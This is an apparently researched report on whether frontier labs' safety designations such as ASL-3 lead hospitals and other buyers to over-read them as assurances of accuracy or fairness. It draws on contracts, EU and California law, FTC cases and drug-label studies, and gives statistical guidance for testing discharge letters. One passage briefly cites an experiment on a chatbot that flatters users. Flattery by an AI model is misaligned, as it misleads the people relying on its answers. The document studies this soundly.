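In its contracts, Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purpose and warns that factual statements "may be false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date. It expressly declines to promise that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy and gives no guarantee of it. ConductAtlas (2026), the tracking service that misreported GPT-5's rating, found the same clause in OpenAI's business terms in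 July, and in this case its excerpt matches OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, still refer to the services agreement.

Disclaimers like these are routine in software contracts, so a hospital learns very little from them about any particular model. They also don't mention designations or bias. A purchasing manager might read the sales page while a lawyer reads the contract, and neither would have a reason to tell the other that "accuracy" means different things in the two documents.

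Anthropic's contract requires customers to notify their own users that factual statements need independent checking. A software vendor that builds on Claude must therefore pass this warning to the hospital, but nothing similar requires the vendor to tell the hospital what ASL-3 covers.

| Document | What the lab says it covers | What the lab says it leaves out | Would a buyer see the limit beside the label? |
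|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 announcement, 2025 | CBRN weapons; theft of weights | Issues unrelated to CBRN | Yes |
| Anthropic: scaling policy, 2026 | Catastrophic risks | "Other concerns", without naming accuracy or bias | Yes, in a 21-page policy |
| Anthropic: model summaries, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, among other risks | No exclusion | Separate accuracy results for some models |
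| Anthropic: healthcare sales page | No designation mentioned | No exclusion; advice to verify | No label there |
| Anthropic: usage policy | No designation mentioned | Requires human review in high-risk fields | No label there |
| Anthropic: commercial terms | No designation mentioned | Disclaims accuracy | No label there |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework and announcement, 2025 | New risks of severe harm in three categories | Persuasion | Yes, but only for persuasion |
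| OpenAI: governance framework announcement, 2026 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | No exclusion | No |
| OpenAI: services agreement, 2025 | No designation mentioned | Disclaims accuracy | No label there |
| Google DeepMind: safety framework, 2026 | Severe risks | "Other risks", unnamed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: frontier safety page | Severe risks, but also promises "reliable" models | "Other risks", unnamed | Yes, below the promise |
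| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro card, as Samadi describes it | Critical Capability Levels | Lists the model's general limitations | Yes, but with definitions elsewhere |

When labs mention a designation, they usually explain what it is for and at most hint at what it doesn't cover. The clear warnings about accuracy are generally in documents that never mention the designation.

### Government testers

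Governments also test frontier models. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a November 2023 paper, the British government said that the new institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any AI system as "safe", and that the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now, according to Anthropic, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The tests covered the models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. Both institutes called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

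Britain's refusal to call any system safe is clearer than anything in the labs' frameworks, but it addresses a different concern from the hospital's. Testers who call their findings preliminary are warning that they may have missed a danger. A reader could accept that warning and still assume that more of the same testing would eventually show whether the discharge letters were right.

### The European Union's AI Act

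Of the laws considered here, the AI Act comes closest to giving a deployer the right to an answer. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required the makers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build those models into their own AI systems enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.

Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents:

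- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy, the licence and the release date
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and how to integrate the model
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing

The list doesn't include test results or designations. For the most powerful models, evaluation results belong in a separate technical file for regulators.

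A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. All three labs signed it. Its Model Documentation Form marks the items that a lab should make available to downstream companies. These largely follow Annex XII, and the form has no field for what a safety designation leaves out. But signatories also commit to answering a downstream company's requests for further information it needs to understand the model, normally within 14 days. The developer of a medical-records product could therefore ask Anthropic whether any test behind ASL-3 involved clinical summaries. A hospital that buys the finished product has no such right under Article 53, because the lab must give the information to the company that integrated the model.

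Another chapter of the Code deals with large-scale risks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by the AI evaluation organisation METR based mainly on that chapter, shows what a lab's framework might look like under it. The imaginary lab always covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. When deciding whether to add other risks, it also considers a model's tendencies, including hallucination, bias and poor reliability. Accuracy and fairness rarely appear in safety frameworks, and here they count as possible causes of large-scale harm to society. A lab could consider them, decide that they didn't reach that scale, and say nothing about error rates in hospitals.

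The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to enforce this duty from 2 August 2026 with fines on model makers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the duty covers the limitations of the model, not of the label. A lab could meet it by warning that its model sometimes invents facts, without mentioning that ASL-3 has no bearing on how often this happens.

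### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new frontier model, all developers must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

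The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons assistance, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Faulty discharge letters that harmed 60 patients over a year, one or two at a time, would not qualify.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a lab advertised that its model "has ASL-3 protections, so doctors can rely on it". The claim about protections could break this law if the model didn't have them. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the claim that would mislead a hospital, that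 doctors can rely on the model, because it is about medicine. The ban also doesn't require a lab that makes no claim about medicine to explain that its label has nothing to do with it.

The labels also come from different documents than the ones labs use for legal compliance. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense in its scaling policy and deals with the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI likewise covers legal requirements in its governance framework and defines "High" and "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. If California wanted labs to explain their designations to buyers, it would have to require that specifically.

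### Claims about accuracy and bias

Ordinary consumer-protection law is better suited to dealing with false claims about hospital products, and Texas has already used it that way. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty.

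Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a figure of this kind, it must explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products, and document the products' limitations. These requirements are very close to a scope statement. But they bind one company for five years, and the settlement followed from a specific claim about accuracy, whereas "ASL-3" is not a claim of that kind.

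The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a similar case about fairness. IntelliVision sold facial-recognition software that it advertised as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed. The final order of January 2025 bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how its performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires competent testing to support any such claim.

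A third case looks most like credential drift. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had used a model built to classify academic writing, and independent tests on general text found it only 53% accurate, barely better than chance. The commission finalised its order in August 2025. Workado applied an accuracy figure for one kind of text to another, whereas someone who reads ASL-3 as a sign of clinical accuracy is relying on a label that was never based on an accuracy figure.

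In all three cases a company made a claim about accuracy or bias that the authorities considered false or unsupported. A lab that publishes an accurate designation has made no such claim. The strongest legal argument for requiring an exclusion anyway comes from the FTC's long-standing deception policy, under which an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. Someone could argue that a seller makes such an omission when it uses "AI Safety Level 3" to promote software for doctors. No known case tests this argument, and a lab could answer that it had published the label's scope in detail. That defence would be harder for a vendor that printed "ASL-3" beside "trusted by clinicians" in a brochure.

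## Does telling people what a credential leaves out stop them from over-reading it?

Frontier labs could add a sentence to their designations stating what they cover and what they don't. There seems to be no published test of this on an AI safety designation, but researchers have tested similar sentences on drug approvals and company audits, where people also read more into a credential than it supports. Short, plain statements usually reduced over-reading of drug approvals, but many people were still mistaken. In an experiment on audit reports, a longer explanation didn't narrow the gap between what auditors do and what readers expect of them.

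### What people think drug approval means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a particular use when it judges that the benefits outweigh the harms. The benefits may still be small, and the evidence may rest on a surrogate outcome, a measurement (such as cholesterol) that stands in for what patients care about (such as heart attacks).

In a trial published in 2011, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, asked 2,944 American adults what FDA approval of a drug means. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Some of the cancer patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* still took approval to mean that a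 drug was "better than the standard of care".

The participants in the 2011 trial also chose between imaginary drugs. In one pair, the first drug reduced heart attacks, while the second had only lowered cholesterol. Some people got no further information. Others read that nobody knew whether the second drug would help patients feel better or live longer, and this note raised the share who chose the first drug from 59% to 71%. Schwartz and Woloshin reproduce its wording on a slide in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*. The other pair were heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one with eight years on the market. A note that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs raised the share who chose the older one from 34% to 53%.

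A third version added advice, such as "Ask for a drug with a longer track record." Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) reported that the advice had no effect on people's choices beyond that of telling them about the gap in the evidence.

A sentence or two of explanation changed the choice of about one person in eight in the cholesterol example and one in five in the heartburn example. But 29% still chose the drug that had only lowered cholesterol, and almost half still chose the new heartburn drug. The choices were also hypothetical, and people made them right after reading the explanation, whereas a hospital may choose a model months after someone there has read about its safeguards.

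Supplying missing information may help more than pointing out that it is missing. In *Presenting information for effective communication*, the doctors Woloshin and Schwartz describe a trial in which 231 people saw advertisements for two drugs for the same condition, one of them substantially more effective. Only 31% of the control group picked the better drug, compared with 68% of those who saw a "drug box", a table of each drug's benefits and side effects. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but this 37-point gain is much larger than the 12- and 19-point gains from the caveats.

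### The word "breakthrough"

Since 2012 the FDA has been able to designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" if it treats a serious condition and preliminary evidence suggests it is substantially better than existing treatments. Most people use "breakthrough" for something much better established. Woloshin and Schwartz cite a 2018 study in a cancer journal that found no statistically significant efficacy advantage for drugs with the designation over those without it.

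In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues gave almost 600 American adults one of five descriptions of the same lung-cancer drug. Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015) reports that 11% of those who read only the facts rated the drug very or completely effective, compared with 23% of those whose description added the word "breakthrough" and 25% of those whose description added "promising".

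Two versions added an explanation that the drug's continued approval "may be" or "is" contingent on further trials. Among people who read the "breakthrough" version, 31% wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives. With the "may be" explanation 16% believed it, and with the "is" explanation 10% did. The drop from 31% is more reliable than the six-point advantage of the firmer wording, which could easily be chance with about 120 people in each group.

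Krishnamurti told Reuters that simple, clearly worded disclosures can reduce these mistakes, according to Doyle, in *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public*. An editorial published with the trial argued that Congress and the FDA should stop using such terms altogether. Woloshin and Schwartz later suggested renaming the designation, perhaps to "potentially promising". Their own trial gives a reason to doubt that this would help, because "promising" inflated people's judgements about as much as "breakthrough" did. Anyone hoping to fix "AI Safety Level 3" by renaming it should test the new name first.

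At the end of the survey, 92% of participants preferred a "breakthrough" drug to one that had shown early promise. This figure probably overstates the word's effect, because only the other drug's description included a caveat that it had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. Many people may have chosen the "breakthrough" drug because of that caveat rather than the word.

### What doctors made of the same label

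Even doctors, who should be harder to mislead, often read too much into FDA approval. Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues (2016), in *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards*, contacted 1,148 internists and specialists, of whom 692 replied. Of these, 73% wrongly believed that approval typically means a drug is as effective as others for the same condition, and 70% wrongly believed that it requires a result that is both statistically significant and clinically important. Only nine respondents answered all three questions about approval correctly.

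The answers about "breakthrough" are more useful for thinking about AI. The designation is based on early evidence that a drug works better than existing ones. 77% of the doctors wrongly said it meant there was high-quality evidence of greater effectiveness, but only 26% said it meant there was high-quality evidence that the drug was safer. Most doctors therefore overestimated the evidence for effectiveness, while far fewer took the label as evidence of a different property, safety.

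A hospital that reads ASL-3 as a sign of accurate discharge letters is applying a label to a property it doesn't cover. Most of these doctors avoided that mistake, which is mildly reassuring, but a quarter made it even with the advantage of separate medical terms for effectiveness and safety. An AI buyer may already think of accuracy as part of "safety."

Kesselheim and colleagues also offered the doctors a choice similar to the one Krishnamurti and colleagues had given the public, and 94% preferred the "breakthrough" drug. Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues (2022), in *Physician Perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation*, repeated the question with 2,126 doctors but replaced the caveat about survival and symptoms with the designation's own definition. Only 59% preferred the "breakthrough" drug. The two groups of doctors weren't identical, but the missing caveat probably explains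 much of the difference. If so, a caveat can have a large effect when only one of two competing products carries it, and a lab that discloses what its designation leaves out could lose customers to one that doesn't.

Paquin and colleagues found that 65% of doctors knew the designation requires only preliminary evidence, compared with 45% in the earlier survey. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because they didn't ask this question of doctors who were not at all familiar with the designation. Cancer specialists were much more familiar with it than primary care doctors, but their understanding wasn't significantly better.

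Knowing the definition may not be enough either. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* (Herink, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 226 pharmacists. In it, 78% answered at least two of three questions about the breakthrough designation correctly, yet 63% were certain that breakthrough drugs represent a major advance. Those shares add up to 141%, so at least two-fifths of the pharmacists must be in both groups.

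### Beliefs and decisions

Kesselheim and colleagues also ran an experiment within their survey. Each doctor read one of four versions of an invented press release about a lung-cancer drug that the FDA had approved because it shrank tumours. The first version contained only the facts. The second added that the FDA had designated the drug a breakthrough, the third also mentioned the speed of the review, and the fourth combined the designation with a warning that the drug's effect on survival was unknown.

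| Doctors who agreed that... | Facts alone | "Breakthrough" | "Breakthrough" and fast review | "Breakthrough" and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug improves survival | 64% | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| there is strong evidence of benefit | 61% | 59% | 55% | 48% |
| they would suggest it to patients with late-stage lung cancer | 93% | 93% | 89% | 89% |

The word "breakthrough" had no visible effect on the doctors, though it did on the public. The warning lowered the share of doctors who held each of the two mistaken beliefs by 13 or 14 percentage points. But half of the doctors who read that the effect on survival was unknown still agreed that the drug improves survival.

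The warning barely changed what the doctors would do. This may be good medicine, since a patient dying of lung cancer might reasonably try an unproven drug. The groups of roughly 180 doctors were also too small to detect a change of a few points. Even so, a hospital manager who learned that ASL-3 has nothing to do with accuracy might likewise stop believing it shows accuracy but still plan to skip the trial.

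A caveat can also make people less willing to act on a claim without clearly making them less certain of it. Cherla's *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* reports a May 2025 survey in which 1,105 American adults imagined being a woman with lung cancer whose doctor had told her about a new drug. They rated how likely they were to take it and how certain they were that it would work, then read one short statement about a gap in the evidence and answered again. The share likely to take the drug fell from 67% to 57%, but the share certain that it would work fell only from 37% to 35%, which could be due to chance. No comparison group answered twice without reading a caveat, so some of the drop may have come from repeating the questions.

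One of Cherla's five statements is close to a warning about fairness. It said that the drug's trials hadn't included patients of the woman's race and ethnicity, so nobody knew how well it would work for patients like her. This made people less willing to take the drug, though learning that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours had a larger effect. A lab could describe a gap in its fairness testing just as concretely, for instance by saying that it has not compared error rates for patients who need an interpreter.

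### Wording and placement

The FDA has run many experiments on disclosures in drug advertising, several of them with doctors, and summarises them in *Completed Research Projects*. In three experiments on advertisements that presented preliminary cancer data, disclosures improved doctors' understanding in some contexts, and the doctors strongly preferred the versions without technical language.

Members of the public also do better with plain wording. The FDA tested a website for an invented drug with a consumer-friendly disclosure, a disclosure based on the technical label for doctors, or no disclosure. RAPS's *FDA to study disclosure information* reports that people preferred the consumer-friendly version and that it helped them understand the drug's approval. In other FDA studies, viewers of TV ads for cancer drugs often assumed that the drugs prolonged life. A disclosure that the study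 of the drug hadn't shown this made viewers up to three times as likely to conclude correctly that the effect on survival was unknown, according to Nelson Mullins' *FDA Studies Foreshadow Potential Changes to Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising*.

Where the disclosure appears also matters. In four FDA studies of very short online drug advertisements, few people clicked on a link to risk information when they first saw it. People were more likely to recognise a serious risk if the advertisement itself mentioned it, but mentioning a risk there could also make those who were looking for information less likely to click for more. This evidence suggests that a system card explaining the scope of ASL-3 will do little for a hospital manager who sees only the label in a vendor's brochure, even if the brochure includes a link.

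Long lists can also mislead readers. When the FDA interviewed doctors about drug labels, it found that they might assume a long list of examples of interacting drugs was complete. So if a lab lists accuracy and fairness as things its designation doesn't cover, some readers might think it does cover patient privacy.

A caveat can also be accurate but too bland. Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Belviq, a weight-loss drug. The FDA required a long-term trial because of concerns that Belviq might increase heart attacks and strokes, but the drug's label stated only that its effect on them "has not been established". A reader could take this to mean there was no particular reason to worry. Similarly, "we did not test accuracy in medicine" would be true but incomplete if a lab had already seen its model make up doses.

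When sellers, including frontier labs, choose what to disclose about a credential, they tend to say more about what supports it than about what it leaves open. The FDA (2022) cites an analysis of drug companies' websites for medicines that had received accelerated approval, which can rest on a surrogate outcome. Of these websites, 27% didn't disclose the accelerated approval. Of the disclosures on the other websites, 84% gave the basis for the approval, but only 68% mentioned that some outcomes were unknown.

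### Auditors' reports

A company's auditor checks whether its accounts are free of material misstatements. Many readers expect more, most often that the auditor will detect fraud, and accountants have studied this "expectation gap" for decades. In a review of the research, Quick points out that part of the gap consists of duties that people can reasonably expect of auditors but that regulations don't impose. So a reader who wants more from an audit hasn't necessarily misunderstood it. Similarly, a hospital that wants AI labs to test clinical accuracy may already understand what ASL-3 covers.

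The profession has tried to close the gap by having auditors explain their role in the report. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) tested this on German auditors and users of financial statements. Everyone read a summary of a firm's accounts, along with either the auditor's opinion alone or a full auditor's report with the explanations of responsibilities that an international standard requires. Users and auditors disagreed strongly about what auditors are responsible for, and the explanations didn't reduce the disagreement.

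This is the most discouraging result for scope statements, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The researchers measured the gap between auditors' and users' views, so an explanation that changed both groups' views equally would have left the gap unchanged. The two groups also largely agreed about how reliable the accounts were, which may matter more to an investor than the auditor's precise duties.

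The explanation that worked for drugs was one specific fact about a drug, which Schwartz and Woloshin's participants read just before choosing whether to take it. The German users instead read standard paragraphs about responsibilities that could apply to any company. A paragraph explaining that "catastrophic risks are not the only risks" seems closer to the auditor's report than to the note about cholesterol. That comparison is only suggestive, since nobody has compared the two styles on the same credential.

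### Supplements and website seals

American law requires food supplements with claims such as "supports healthy joints" to carry a disclaimer that begins, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues reviewed the research on this disclaimer in *Health Affairs* in 2015 and concluded that it does not reliably communicate what it is meant to (*Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*).

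One plausible reason is that the disclaimer states that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim without explaining why that matters. Shoppers have reason to be cautious only if they know what an FDA evaluation would involve and that nobody else has done an equivalent one. Similarly, "Anthropic has not evaluated this model for clinical use" could fail to caution a manager who assumes that the software vendor has evaluated it.

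A disclaimer would not fix the problem that economist Benjamin Edelman found with website seals. His 2011 paper, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, used independent data on site safety to compare sites with and without a TRUSTe privacy seal. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites it certified, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. A stricter scheme, BBBOnline, appeared to have some positive value.

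The seal was more common among bad sites than its buyers would have guessed, and the likelihood ratio implied that a visitor should have trusted a certified site slightly less. Frontier labs' designations probably don't have this problem, because a lab applies ASL-3 when its tests raise a concern about weapons, not when it needs to reassure customers. But a voluntary "safe AI" certificate that any vendor could buy might have it.

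### Labels on AI systems

Experiments on AI labels have mostly tested whether a label raises trust, not whether people understand its limits. In a 2023 study of certification labels, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others. The label increased people's trust and willingness to use an AI system, and the effect was stronger where the stakes were higher. A label on a medical system might therefore have more influence than one on a music recommender, which is a problem if the label certifies the wrong property.

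The label did less to ease worries about performance than worries about data protection. Wischnewski and colleagues, whose seals generally had no effect on trust, found that participants most wanted AI seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but understood these seals least.

The experiment with the flattering chatbot comes closest to measuring whether a message about one property affects trust in another. Its warning about flattery also slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's performance, but a favourable label may not have a similar effect. People also had more reason to let a warning about flattery affect their trust in the chatbot's performance than a hospital would have to treat ASL-3 as evidence about the quality of a model's discharge letters.

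A direct test would show people a label such as ASL-3, with and without a statement of what it covers, and then ask how accurate they think the model is. None of these experiments did that, so almost all the evidence on stating exclusions comes from outside AI.

### Rules that forbid the over-reading

Some regulators don't rely on readers to absorb an explanation. They prohibit sellers from using a credential in ways that invite the wrong conclusion.

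Medical devices are the clearest case. Many, including most AI-based medical software, reach the American market after the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This clearance is different from approval, and the FDA often grants it without new clinical trials. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.97, a company illegally misbrands its device if it uses its compliance with this process to create an impression of official approval, even if it never claims approval outright.

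The international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 restricts how companies use the certification marks for their management systems. A factory can be certified for how it manages quality, but that doesn't show that any particular ball bearing it makes is good. The standard therefore bars the factory from putting the mark on its products or packaging, or using it in any other way that people could take as certifying the product. It also bars certified laboratories from putting the mark on their test reports, where a reader might think it certified the result. A company may still state on its packaging that it has a certified management system, as long as the statement doesn't imply that the product is certified.

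This standard is relevant to AI companies because they can be certified for how they manage AI under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A vendor with that certification couldn't properly put the certification mark on a report of its model's accuracy. "ASL-3" isn't a mark of this kind, so the vendor could put it on the report without breaking the standard.

The FTC's Green Guides explain how the agency applies the law on deception to environmental marketing. They warn that an environmental seal which doesn't convey the basis for the award probably suggests that the product is good for the environment in general, which hardly any seller could prove. To avoid deceiving people, a seller who uses such a seal should add clear and prominent wording that limits it to specific benefits. If there are too many to list, the seller can state beside the seal that virtually all products affect the environment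 and refer customers to a website for details.

The advice on seals fits the evidence on over-reading fairly well, because it calls for stating a seal's limits where buyers see the seal. Its reliance on a website is a weakness, because few people clicked on the links in the FDA's studies. The guides also aren't binding, so the FTC would have to show in each case that a seal was deceptive.

All three sets of rules apply to anyone who uses the credential to sell something, which matters when a label passes from a lab to a cloud company to a vendor. They also need someone to enforce them. A certification body can withdraw a certificate from a factory that misuses its mark, but Anthropic both issues the ASL-3 label and benefits from it. Prohibiting sellers from misusing a label also doesn't stop buyers from misreading it on their own.

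### Professional buyers

People who buy AI for hospitals, banks and law firms should be less likely to rely on a label than the patients and shoppers in most of these studies. They usually decide less hastily, often have a legal duty to look into what they buy, and can ask the vendor for evidence.

The studies of doctors are the best guide to how much disclosure helps, and their results are mixed. Doctors didn't respond to the word "breakthrough" in a press release the way the public did, but most of them misunderstood both the designation and ordinary approval, which they deal with all the time. Deak (2016), in *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards*, connects these findings to the "learned intermediary" rule in American law, under which a drug maker generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The rule works only if doctors understand the warning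 and act on it.

People who are told what a credential leaves out may not pass it on. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* reports research in which fewer than half of the doctors said they tell patients when a drug's approval rested on a surrogate measure, and at least a third didn't consider the fact relevant. A software vendor is in a similar position between an AI lab and a hospital, but also profits from the sale. Even a clear scope statement from Anthropic might therefore not reach the hospital.

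Experts seem to judge evidence well when they see it. In another FDA experiment, doctors could distinguish rigorous drug studies from weak ones whether they read about them in a journal abstract or a sales brochure. Time pressure affected how confident they were in the data. Real conditions may be harder, since some of the health professionals the FDA interviewed spend 30 seconds or less on promotional material about a new drug.

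Drugs and AI designations differ in two other ways. The FDA examines a drug's effectiveness before approving it, so a doctor who overestimates an approved drug is exaggerating real evidence. ASL-3 contains no evidence about discharge letters, which could make a hospital's mistake easier to correct. However, doctors can read a drug's trials and see how their own patients respond to it, while a hospital buying a model for the first time may have only the label and the vendor's word, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

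Researchers could measure the effect on professional buyers by adding a fourth group to an experiment on ASL-3 and hospital software. This group would read about the ASL-3 protections and a plain sentence stating that the tests behind them didn't measure accuracy in medical work. If the sentence reduced the share of people with a mistaken belief from 64% to 50%, as the warning did among doctors, about 190 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it reduced the share making a particular decision only from 93% to 89%, researchers would need about 800 people per group.

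## What must a deployer check for itself?

A hospital manager can know exactly what ASL-3 covers and still not know whether AI-written discharge summaries will be right. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 34% of American hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries for patients in 2025. Whether those summaries are good enough is a question about each hospital's use of AI, so the hospital has to answer it with its own records and staff.

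### How to test discharge letters

The hospital should start by deciding which mistakes matter. A missing blood thinner is far more likely to kill someone than a clumsy sentence, so a single "quality" score would hide the errors the hospital most needs to count. It could, for example, count every letter that leaves out a medicine or gets a dose wrong.

The deployer then needs real cases, drawn at random from recent discharges. If doctors pick the cases, they may choose tidy records or memorable patients, and a vendor's demonstration cases are likely to be even tidier. The sample should include long stays, transfers between wards and records with missing pages. Someone also has to remove the doctor's original letter from each record, because a model that can copy it will look better than it is.

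The test cases have to resemble real use because an error rate depends on the cases as much as on the model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a voice-based patient monitoring system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments. Anyone who tested it only on daily activities would have overestimated how well it worked. For the same reason, the hospital should test the vendor's whole product with the lab's filters switched on, and include letters from the infectious diseases ward, because a filter might pass those to a weaker model.

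The hospital should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because a team that has spent months on a project can usually find reasons to accept a 3% error rate. It can base the mark on how well staff do now, by having doctors grade a sample of the letters they already write. If junior doctors leave out a medicine in 4% of letters, a model that does so in 2% is an improvement, and a hospital that required 1% would reject the model and keep the higher error rate.

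Doctors or pharmacists have to grade the letters against the full record, since a letter that leaves out a medicine can still read well. They shouldn't know whether a person or the model wrote each letter. It helps if two of them grade some of the same letters separately, because frequent disagreement would mean that the definition of an error is too vague. If the hospital changes its instructions to the model after seeing the results, it needs fresh letters for the next test, because the changes may have fixed only the mistakes it happened to find.

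The hospital has to record which patients needed an interpreter and count the errors in their letters separately to find any unfair gap in error rates. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse for one group of patients, one hospital or one generation of equipment.

The same paper advises hospitals to treat each model update as a formal change, with criteria set in advance, a documented approval and a way to go back to the old version. This could be a lot of work, since Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. A hospital can save some effort by running the old and new versions on the same records and having a pharmacist look first at the letters where the medicines or doses differ. It should add some new records each time, because somebody may have tuned the instructions to the old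 ones.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the doctors check 300 letters and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the model makes a serious error in a fraction p of letters, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in n cases, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So the hospital can be fairly confident that the model makes a serious error in at most about one letter in 100.

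Now suppose that 30 of the 300 letters were for patients who needed an interpreter. The upper limit for them is 3/30, or 10%, so the hospital hasn't ruled out a serious error in one of every ten of their letters. A perfect overall score doesn't rule this out either, because these patients are only a tenth of the sample. If their error rate were 10% and everyone else's were zero, the overall rate would be 1%. Even if the true rate in this group were 5%, a sample of 30 letters would contain no serious errors about one time in five.

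| Letters checked | Upper limit with no errors found | Upper limit with one error found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The hospital needs 300 letters from the interpreter group to bring that group's limit down to 1%. If it sampled at random, it would have to check about 3,000 letters to get that many. Drawing 300 from each group, 600 in all, takes much less work. The hospital can then get the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of patients.

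The table also shows that a small test can often reject a good model. Suppose the hospital requires an upper limit no higher than 1%. With 300 letters, a single error fails the model. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the hospital can tolerate, would make at least one error in 300 letters 78% of the time. The hospital can avoid rejecting many good models only by checking more letters.

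These limits assume that the sample is random and that the graders catch every error. If the graders catch only four in five, a 1% limit on the errors they find is a 1.25% limit on the errors the model makes. A sample of 300 typed records also gives no limit on the error rate for blurred scans.

### How many hospitals test

The best figures come from American hospitals and concern predictive models, which calculate things like a patient's risk of readmission. In a 2025 study led by Paige Nong, 61% of hospitals that used such models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota.

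Newer figures are higher. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) presents results from a national survey. In 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI reported that all or most of their models had been evaluated for accuracy with the hospital's or health system's own data, up from 63% a year earlier. The share for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

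Nearly all of the improvement came from hospitals that belong to a larger system:

| Tested all or most models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hospitals in a system | 66% | 76% |
| Accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Bias, hospitals in a system | 46% | 62% |
| Bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |

Few hospitals said they had tested none of their models, and more didn't know whether testing had been done. In 2024, 15% couldn't say whether anyone had tested for accuracy and 21% couldn't say whether anyone had tested for bias, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

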